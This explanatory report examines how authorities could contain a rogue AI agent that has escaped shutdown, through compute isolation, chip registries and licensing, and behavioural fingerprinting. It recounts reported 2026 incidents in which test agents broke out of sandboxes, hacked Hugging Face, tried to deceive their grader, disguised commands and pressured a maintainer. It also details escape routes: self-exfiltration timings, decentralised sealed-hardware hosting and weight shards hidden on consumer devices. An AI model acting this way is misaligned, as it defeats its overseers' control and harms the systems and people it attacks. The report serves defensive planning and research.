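# Responding to a rogue AI agent that cannot be shut down: isolating compute, identification, surveillance and sanctions on hosts

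## What an escaped AI agent is and why it may be impossible to switch off

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task over many steps with little or no supervision. It reads web pages, writes and runs code, and sends messages. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Normally a person or company starts the agent, pays for the machines it runs on and can stop it at any time. They lose that ability if the agent starts running on computers that its developer does not control and whose owners cannot turn it off, refuse to, or do not know it is there.

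A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own, outside the intentions and control of its developer, its operator and everyone else. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" for the more serious case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An engineer can sometimes stop a rogue agent simply by cancelling the job it runs in. Whether a rogue agent leads to loss of control depends largely on whose machines it runs on.

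### What a copy needs to keep running

A model's weights are the file of numbers that training produces. The file does nothing in storage, but anyone who has it and suitable hardware can run the model many times over. Each running instance, together with its hardware, is a copy. A response can aim for containment, which stops the agent from spreading and acting but may not remove every copy, or for eradication, which removes all copies and any stored weights from which the agent could start again.

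Running a copy of an agent takes compute, meaning processors (above all AI accelerator chips), memory and power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That is more than a single accelerator's memory, so each copy needs several chips linked together. Smaller models need far less, and some run on a laptop. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay on agents that no one owns, the compute needed to run them is the only technological limit on how much they can multiply, and people would have to devise and enforce almost all other limits.

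A copy's host is the owner or operator of the computer it runs on, whether or not they know the copy is there. The host jurisdiction is the state with legal authority over the place where the computer is located. A copy needs hardware, power, a network connection, money to pay for the machines (unless it steals the use of them), and usually an account with the provider that rents them out. Some providers run know-your-customer checks, verifying who a customer is before serving them.

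The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a set of tests called RepliBench around these needs. AISI divides the problem into four abilities: getting hold of the model's own weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and staying on those machines for long periods.

An agent could also spread more easily by copying only the software around the model (its instructions, memory and connections to other programs) to a new machine. This software is small, and a model company's servers would still do the heavy computation. Such a copy stops working when the company closes the account.

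Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, tried to say exactly when an agent would no longer depend on anybody's consent. They call an agent self-sovereign if it can work without human supervision, pay its own way, move or copy itself between providers, and change its methods when circumstances change. The financial condition is a simple inequality. Over some period, say a week, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

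E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the computation wasted on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels, each with its own weakness.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, at a sponsor's expense | End the process or revoke its credentials |
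| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shut it down at its one host, whatever its bank balance |
| 3 | Set up new copies elsewhere | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Also revise its own code and tactics | As at level 3, against a target that adapts |

The jump from level 2 to level 3 matters most for planning a response. One company or one court order can shut down a level 2 agent, even if it is rich, but no single host can shut down an agent that has reached level 3.

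### What has happened so far

In 2026 newspapers applied the word "rogue" to very different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Breaking out means leaving the enclosure in which a developer or tester has placed the agent. Full escape means continuing to run beyond the developer's reach. Insider infiltration means abusing a position inside an organisation. As of 9 October 2026, Sourbut considered the first two to have happened and the last two to be hypothetical, though perhaps near.

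His running example involved both breaking out and breaking in. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test, ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised shared message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

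Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve because of an oversight in the test's design. They looked for ways to deceive the program that graded them, and that search led to the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to learn how the grader worked, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own commands on 41 of its server processes, obtained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running their first command inside a single Hugging Face process to controlling several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had worked out that an autonomous AI system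 was responsible but did not know which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI started investigating after an alert on 19 July about activity inside its own network, and on 20 July the investigation led it to connect its agents with the attack.

The weights stayed on OpenAI's compute, and the model ran there even while the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. The agents also used a computer rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a relay. According to Hyperdimensional, someone could have physically unplugged OpenAI's hardware as a last resort.

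OpenAI stopped the active tests and deleted the accounts and processes the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every workload using that family of internal models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model involved and the models derived from it.

Conditions for a shutdown were about as favourable as possible, since one company was dealing with its own machines and had complete legal authority and full logs. Even so, OpenAI found another version of the model still running on 29 July, nine days after it had made the connection. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. There had also been an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced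 it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to several such missed signals.

OpenAI, METR and the victim agree on the broad outline, but the details are less certain. METR did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of the shutdown comes only from OpenAI. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they also found that an agent had successfully disguised a command it had run.

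The agents did not try to survive. As Hyperdimensional points out, they neither copied their weights nor looked for replacement compute, and on METR's account much of the activity ended when the runs did. The episode is therefore not evidence that current agents seek to escape, or that they would fail if they tried. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

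Other disclosures followed within three weeks:

- On 20 July, one day before it made the Hugging Face case public, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had got onto the internet and published benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub that it had instructions to keep private, as told in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.
- At the end of July Anthropic announced that a review of its past tests had turned up three occasions on which its models had started hacking real organisations. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI then disclosed that the same firm had made the same mistake with its models. Both cases are in Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.
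- In the first week of August AISI reported that between 25 and 28 July it too had lost control of agents under test, which ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the worst case an agent mistook a real open-source software project for part of its test. It set up false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept harmful code.
- Meta also had a case, which it learned of from a testing partner, according to Simonnet, in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*.

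Furze (2026) holds in *Rogue AI* that none of the summer's incidents counts as rogue AI, and a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) said the Anthropic agents had done "exactly what human beings told them to do". They are right that these agents were pursuing tasks people had set, but an agent's motive matters less to someone trying to stop it than who controls the machines it runs on. The attack on Hugging Face also meets the definition above, because no one at OpenAI intended it or knew of it while it was happening.

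### Three ways to lose the off switch

Most discussion of how an agent might escape focuses on self-exfiltration, in which a model transfers its own weights to computers that its developer does not control. The agents in the Hugging Face case used some of the same skills to move large amounts of data out of other people's systems, but a frontier model's weights are a much larger file, and its developer has every reason to guard them closely. A human thief could also steal the weights. Transformer's article on internal deployment raises the possibility that a malicious employee might get an AI system to hand over its own weights to a foreign government. The article also describes how deeply models already work inside the companies that make them. By Anthropic's own figure, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. Insider infiltration is therefore also a concern, because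 an agent with that sort of access would not need to break in from outside.

An AI model does not need to escape to be beyond its developer's control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is a harmless example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing firm Z.ai, on its own hardware because the safety filters of the commercial models it tried could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Z.ai had no way to switch that copy off. The same would be true if someone downloaded such a model, connected it to tools and gave it a harmful or careless instruction. Furze mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, though he does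 not count that as rogue AI either. In such cases, responders have to work through the hosts, because the developer cannot intervene.

Some people take the remaining route and deliberately place agents on decentralised infrastructure so that no operator can stop them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes three components of such a system. Decentralised compute networks sell processing time to any buyer, including software, without requiring an account or a company. Trusted execution environments are sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. A blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together, holds the agent's money and records. An agent can generate its own cryptographic keys inside the sealed area. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that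 even the person who launched the agent then cannot extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place.

Both papers cite Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, as a live example. Its agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to pay for their operation, and create successor agents. Sealed hardware protects an agent's secrets from its host, but the host can still turn off the machine, so the claim that no human can stop these agents is somewhat overstated. The design does prevent any one person from shutting down an agent everywhere, so stopping it requires finding each host and persuading or compelling them to act. Qu and colleagues add that most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty coins, and would suffer badly if the platforms they use changed their rules.

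Qu and colleagues expect profit to be one motive for building an agent that cannot be shut down, because an agent that depends on no single platform is harder for a platform to suspend. A developer who wants the income may share a wallet with the agent's copies, which leaves a way to act against them, since whoever controls the wallet can withdraw the funds. That option disappears if the copies have independent wallets. Other builders may release agents as experiments or out of conviction. According to Hyperdimensional, some people, a few of them well funded, have said they intend to release swarms of such agents. Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments would make these agents rarer but not impossible. That seems right, but having fewer agents would still help considerably when someone has to track down every copy.

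### How close agents are to surviving alone

The best public measurements of the abilities involved come from AISI. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the leading models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These tests score each step separately. A model may obtain compute in one exercise and install a copy of a model in another, without having to complete the whole sequence while defenders try to stop it. AISI cautions that the abilities are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments".

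Those scores date from the third quarter of 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. The Hugging Face attack suggests that breaking into well-run systems has become easier for AI agents since then. It is much weaker evidence about their ability to get money, open accounts and keep themselves running. Hetzscholdt, in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, wrote in September 2026 that no frontier model could yet replicate itself from start to finish, and that the main obstacles were identity checks and long-term persistence. He is a commentator and ran no tests of his own, so his claim is weaker evidence than AISI's.

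Earning enough to keep running also looked hard for an agent when Qu and colleagues surveyed the evidence in April 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, one of the best agents of 2025 completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. But they also cite a developer whose agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose maker put its running cost at about one dollar an hour, or $168 a week. Together, those figures would just about let an agent break even, but they come from different systems and from interested parties, and nobody has shown that such income lasts. Still, an agent would need only one narrow line of work that pays, and crime is an obvious candidate. It could also avoid much of the running cost by using other people's machines without permission.

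According to Sourbut's assessment of 9 October 2026, the latest public statement on the question, no known agent has escaped its developer and then sustained itself on outside hardware. The closest cases are agents that people deliberately put on decentralised networks, and these remain limited in skill and income. The assessment would not include an escape that happened later or that nobody had noticed.

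There are five views on how to deal with such an agent, and many authors combine them. The first is to isolate the computers the agent uses, or deny it access to more. The second is to identify the agent, watch it and restrict what it can do while it runs. The third is to put pressure on the places that host it, including through sanctions on states. The fourth is to take measures with worldwide reach, such as shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or sending other AI systems after the agent. The fifth is that nearly everything depends on preparation before an escape. Supporters of these views disagree about whether anyone can find the copies faster than they spread, whether governments and companies would act together in time, and at what point the response would do more harm than the agent.

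## Isolating the computers it runs on

An agent can change its accounts, name and tactics, but every copy has to run on a machine somewhere. Proponents of isolation see this as the agent's weak point because the machines that can run a capable model are scarce, expensive and hard to hide. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat compute as the main place for governments to intervene. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reaches a similar position from emergency planning. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supply. He puts data centres first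 because shutting them down would probably do the least damage to everyone else.

Production of the chips is concentrated in a few dozen advanced factories. Only a few allied countries help make the most advanced chips, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security.

Chip owners are harder to identify once the chips leave the factory. Large cloud companies and AI developers keep them in big data centres. Neoclouds, younger companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, have more, and universities, government laboratories and ordinary firms run their own servers. No public register counts all these chips, and published figures cover only some of them. Nvidia's location software covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines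 attached*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped by then. Isolation can work without a complete register, but most of the hardware that can run a large model must be at known addresses, with owners who will cooperate.

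### What a large model needs and how fast it can move

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 1.05 terabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.13 terabytes in total. That leaves about 78 gigabytes for the intermediate results the model keeps for the text it is processing. Eight of these chips are therefore the minimum, and long tasks or many simultaneous ones would need more.

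The time to send the file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the line. At 10 gigabits per second, 8.4 trillion bits take 840 seconds. The table gives the times for slower lines and for two smaller files.

| Model file | 141 GB chips needed to hold it | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion parameters at 8 bits (1.05 TB) | 8 | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days |
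| The same model at 4 bits (525 GB) | 4 | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours | 4.9 days |
| 30 billion parameters at 4 bits (15 GB) | 1 | 12 seconds | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours |

These times are best cases for the agent, since they assume a steady line with no other traffic, but they are still uncomfortably short. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack. When an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A transfer at 10 gigabits per second would finish in half that time. At 1 gigabit per second, responders would still have about two hours after the 30 minutes ran out. In July, before the rule existed, twelve days passed between the agents' first contact with the public internet and OpenAI's discovery that they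 had attacked Hugging Face. That was long enough for even the slowest transfer of the full model, had the agents attempted one.

People have no time to deliberate when the weights are being copied between two well-connected data centres. Stopping the transfer midway would require an alarm that cuts the connection automatically, or a standing limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. A cap of 10 megabits per second would lengthen the transfer from fourteen minutes to more than nine days. According to Axios, OpenAI says it is aiming for a fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

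To run a copy from the transferred file, the agent still has to find eight free accelerators with fast links between them, install itself and keep control of them. Gruetzemacher uses "self-exfiltration window" for the short period when a capable system has escaped but has no spare infrastructure and still depends on computers that responders can identify. The transfer time determines how soon this window opens, but defenders have more influence over how long it stays open, which depends on how quickly the agent can get a second and third server.

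### Closing off a suspect machine

Ring-fencing means cutting off a set of computers, or denying the agent access to them, so that it cannot spread or act beyond a known boundary. Gruetzemacher puts measures that affect no more than one facility in the mildest of his three classes of response. The second class includes shutting down whole clusters or cloud regions. He expects few cases in between, because an agent that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many. Acting quickly at the first site is therefore especially valuable. The steps are much the same as for any serious computer break-in.

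Responders first have to work out which machines are involved. A cloud provider can usually do this best, because it can see which account rented a server, how hard the accelerators are working and where the traffic goes. Some data-centre owners rent out only space and power, and they see little beyond electricity use and cabling. Network operators see addresses and traffic volumes. Governments can contribute intelligence and, where the law allows, compel companies to hand over records. Machines are easy to miss. In July, OpenAI overlooked a running version of the model for nine days while searching its own systems.

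Next, responders cut the machines' outside connections while leaving the power on. The cloud provider can change a server's traffic rules, and the data-centre owner can pull the cable. If neither acts, a network operator can block the server's addresses from outside. All the routes out, including remote-management links and storage shared with other machines, have to close at about the same time, or the agent may leave through one that is still open. Responders also revoke the agent's passwords and access keys. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch, which according to Axios can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It helps only if the agent depends on credentials that the operator controls.

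The provider or owner can copy the machine's memory and disks once it is cut off from the network but still running. The memory may contain the agent's instructions, its keys and traces of where it sent other copies of itself, and most of that is lost when the machine is turned off. But the agent can keep deleting or disguising records while it runs, so responders have to be quick, and in an acute emergency they may skip this step. The copy will also be incomplete if the agent runs in a sealed area of the processor, as the Spore.fun agents can.

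The data-centre owner can then turn the machine off whatever the software does, which is the main advantage of acting on hardware. But this may not end the incident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Shutdown works if people can recognise the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Those conditions are realistic for a rented server that does nothing else, but much less so for a system that other services depend on.

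Responders also have to check any system that shared storage, passwords or a network with the suspect machine. In the July case, later agents got back into OpenAI's systems using material that earlier ones had left in storage. The cloud provider or owner therefore has to search for stored weights as well as running programs, and replace every key that the agent could have read. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis, and keeping containment in place until the threat has gone.

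The last step is to keep the agent from obtaining new computing capacity. Cloud providers can refuse accounts and identities connected with it and warn their competitors, and checks on payments and accounts can help. A government may have to order providers to do this, or at least make it lawful for them to share customers' details. A provider can usually suspend its own customer under its contract, without waiting for a court, but it has no power over servers in someone else's building. A government can act against those servers if they are on its own territory. If they are in a state that refuses to isolate them, it has to rely on diplomacy and sanctions.

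### MIRI's requirements for an emergency

An appendix to Barnett and colleagues' paper on planned restrictions on AI development lists what authorities would need in order to shut down a dangerous system quickly. The first item is a way to find the physical hardware that rogue AIs run on, for example from an internet address. At best, the agent has reached only a few data centres that are easy to find and shut off; at worst, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Watermarks in AI-generated text and tools that recognise such text might help, but Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

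The second item is reducing the agent's spread. One proposal is for cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms to check customers' identities strictly or require proof that they are human. Other proposals are to find and fix security flaws before an agent can exploit them, and to run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue systems. A further item is fail-safe mechanisms for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, so that an AI failure in one place does not cause failures elsewhere.

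Barnett and colleagues list shutdown itself under "last-resort" measures. They consider it relatively straightforward technically for systems confined to data centres, but do not know whether it is possible at all for a system spread widely over personal computers. The options they list for further research, such as cutting parts of the electricity grid, are drastic. Their doubt carries some weight because MIRI has good reason to want an off switch to work. A longer research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), leaves the shutdown of an escaped AI as an open question and suggests computer worms as an analogy. But a worm is usually small enough to run on almost any vulnerable machine, unlike a model with a terabyte of weights.

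Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each technique is. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting chip use at the data-centre level all score high, meaning that they face no technological hurdles. Chips that report their own location, limits built into chips and any monitoring of consumer computers score low, meaning that no working prototype exists. The ratings date from mid-2025, and Barnett and colleagues call them preliminary. The situation for chip location has changed since then.

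### Knowing who has the chips

Four tools would make ring-fencing faster: checks on cloud customers, chip registries, ways to verify where chips are, and chips that stop working without a current licence. Governments and companies have developed these tools mostly to keep American chips from China, and what they cover reflects that purpose.

Know-your-customer checks can cover who owns the company renting the machines and what it wants them for. An agent would have to present a convincing false identity or find a person willing to act for it. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has put pressure on data centres worldwide to make such checks. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued it. It is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing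 export controls (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

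Suppliers are expected to show that they lack such knowledge by keeping records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre will not answer questions about its customers, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

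These duties are a poor fit for a rogue agent because they concern a customer's nationality and ownership, not whether a real person is behind the account. The threshold is also high, equal to the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough to run 93 copies of the model in the example, at eight chips each. An agent posing as a small firm in a country outside the embargoed group would not trigger the rule. Still, data centres that have to keep customer records will be quicker to answer investigators.

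A registry would record which chips exist, where they are and who owns them. No general registry exists, but parts of one are appearing. Under the November rule, chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, in which case monthly reports are enough, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. A registry needs no new technology, only reports from manufacturers and buyers. However, Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking chips becomes harder the longer governments put it off.

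Location verification checks whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. One method measures how long the chip takes to reply to a server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond of the request must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. An owner can make a chip look farther away by slowing its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to find a building, so responders would also need an address from the owner's records.

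The semiconductor industry's American trade association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the tracking bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia settled much of the argument by announcing that neoclouds outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which reads data from the server and sends it to Nvidia. The software supports the company's last three generations of data-centre chips, and on the newer two it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia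 has given no start date and named no penalties. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, so location tracking would not detect an agent that had hijacked a legitimate server, because the chip would not have moved.

The bill, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year and let it choose between several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise,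 objects that owners could move chips before a predictable inspection. The larger gap for responding to a rogue agent is that the bill covers only exported chips, so those in American data centres would not need the mechanism.

The most powerful of these tools is a renewable operating licence. In the CNAS design, a security module on each data-centre chip checks that its built-in software is up to date and that it holds a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews at intervals. Without a valid key, the module blocks the chip. Responders who knew which chips an agent was using could withhold the next renewal even if the host could not be reached or refused to cooperate. With monthly renewals, however, a copy could run for up to a month after they had identified it. Shorter intervals would reduce the delay but make every legitimate user more dependent on the licensing system.

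Many chips on sale already have parts of this design. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden it against people with physical access to the chip who want to defeat the lock. Hardening is easier when the host is an unwitting victim, because the lock then has to withstand only the agent's software and not physical tampering. But a system that can switch off the world's accelerators would be a target, and Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could use it against other AI systems. Neither the November rule nor the Chip Security Act, as Eastland describes it, requires operating licences. CNAS suggested that manufacturers could add an early version to exported chips through a software update. Full protection would require new generations of hardware, and older chips would stay in use for years.

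### Copies outside the large data centres

The case for isolation weakens as the agent needs less hardware. Storing the example model at 4 bits per parameter instead of 8 halves the file, so four chips can hold it, usually with some loss of quality. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on one good gaming card, and an ordinary fast connection can transfer its file in two minutes. Supporters of isolation reply that such a model is far less capable, so a copy that has to shrink to survive has lost much of its power to do harm. That is true of models from the same period, but developers keep making models of a given size more capable. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of any monitoring scheme, but concede that this may not be possible if advanced models have spread or dangerous activities come to need little compute.

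When a company or a wealthy enthusiast buys its own eight-chip server, there is no cloud provider to check the customer or suspend the account. If the owner does not know the agent is running there, a phone call may be enough. An owner who is willingly hosting the agent is harder to deal with, but the server still needs several kilowatts of power and a network connection, which a local operator can cut once someone has found the machine. Sales records would help to find it, which is the practical argument for a registry that covers small buyers as well as large ones.

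Smuggled chips appear in no reliable record. CNAS (2024) cited an estimate that buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025. Every thousand would be enough for 125 copies of the example model. Official investigations can be slow. Commerce Department agents spent months looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The company was blacklisted only on 23 November 2026, as Lau and colleagues recount. People who smuggle chips generally want them for their own work, so smuggled chips are no more available to an agent than any others, and their owners have as much reason to resent an intruder. But those owners may not report the intruder, for fear of exposing the chips.

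Chips that never fell under American rules may matter more in the long run. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman that gives no source for the number. He opposes the Chip Security Act because strict US satellite rules in 1998 led foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products, and he expects the same with chips. If he is right, a mandatory lock would let responders control only a shrinking share of the world's hardware. Advocates of licensing can answer that cutting off even part of the supply makes it harder for an agent to grow, and that China has its own reasons to want the same control over its chips. The second point is plausible but depends on cooperation that does not exist yet.

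The agent could also split one model across many ordinary devices. The example model would need 44 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each for its weights alone. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the calculation has to pass through every device in turn. If each hop over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 2.2 seconds and a step of 1,000 tokens takes 37 minutes. A data-centre server would normally finish that step in under a minute. The network could work on many tasks at once, so its total output might still be considerable, but each chain of reasoning would be slow, and losing any device would interrupt it unless the agent kept spares. Such an agent would struggle to carry out an attack like July's, in which taking control of several clusters took less than 13 hours.

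Storing an AI agent's weights takes less powerful hardware than running the agent. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices and restarts once the authorities relax their measures. He accepts that running it on those devices might be impractically slow, but the pieces could stay there until data-centre hardware becomes available again. Isolating data centres would contain such an agent while the restrictions lasted but would not eradicate it.

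## Identifying, watching and restricting it while it runs

Some copies of the agent may survive isolation, on machines nobody has found or in states that will not act. Supporters of a policing approach think societies could live with such an agent as they live with organised crime, or with malware that keeps coming back after each clean-up. Police watch organised crime, make it harder to run and try to prevent the worst of it, but they do not expect to abolish it.

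The case for this approach is that an agent depends on other people. It has to earn or steal money, pay for machines, communicate and open accounts, and each of these usually leaves records with a bank, platform or network operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. Defenders also start with far more compute than a fugitive agent, and they can get records by court order, whereas the agent would have to break into systems to get them. These advantages help only once defenders can distinguish the agent's activity from everything else online.

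### Recognising a model by its behaviour

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour or internal numbers that distinguishes it from other models. *AdaptPrint* (2026) contrasts this with a watermark, which is usually added on purpose. Investigators who seize a copy's weights can examine them directly. Identifying the agent only from what it does is harder, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a significant performance gap between the two approaches.

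Current agents are fairly easy to tell from people, at least in experiments. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a website that recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Their classifier scored 0.9994 for both precision (how often its labels were right) and recall (how much of each group it identified). Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected only one of the seven agents.

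However, the classifier was tested on only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the 546 that the students produced. Even if it made no mistakes on those sessions, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.7%, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sessions without an error, from many more people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a similar study, had 30 human participants.

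Identifying which model an agent uses is harder. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used clicks, scrolling and timing to distinguish 14 known models. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 45% to 96% depending on the model and task. It fell to near chance when they changed the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Training on examples from both harnesses recovered most of the loss. Models missing from the training data were only modestly easy to detect as unknown, and most scored somewhat above 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

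In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) came closer to the conditions of a real investigation. They had agents based on 15 models attack decoy services, then tried to name each model from the traces it left. They succeeded in 90–92% of runs on two of the decoys, mostly because the agents gave their model's name when the service required one. When they used only behaviour, mainly writing style, they were right in 36–54% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

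They also told agents based on six of the models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92% of runs, but the classifier still identified the right model from their behaviour in 77%. That figure is somewhat inflated because the classifier had already seen the same models, task and harnesses. The experiments included no human attackers, so they don't show how often the method would mistake a person for an AI. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports 96.0% accuracy against agents with disguised identities, but the investigator must be able to give the agent specially designed inputs.

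Even a correct match has limits as evidence. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cautions that similar behaviour does not prove that two models share the same weights, and cites work in which researchers tuned a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. Identifying the model also does not identify the particular copy, because agents from the same release share the same hash, a short code computed from the weights file (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026).

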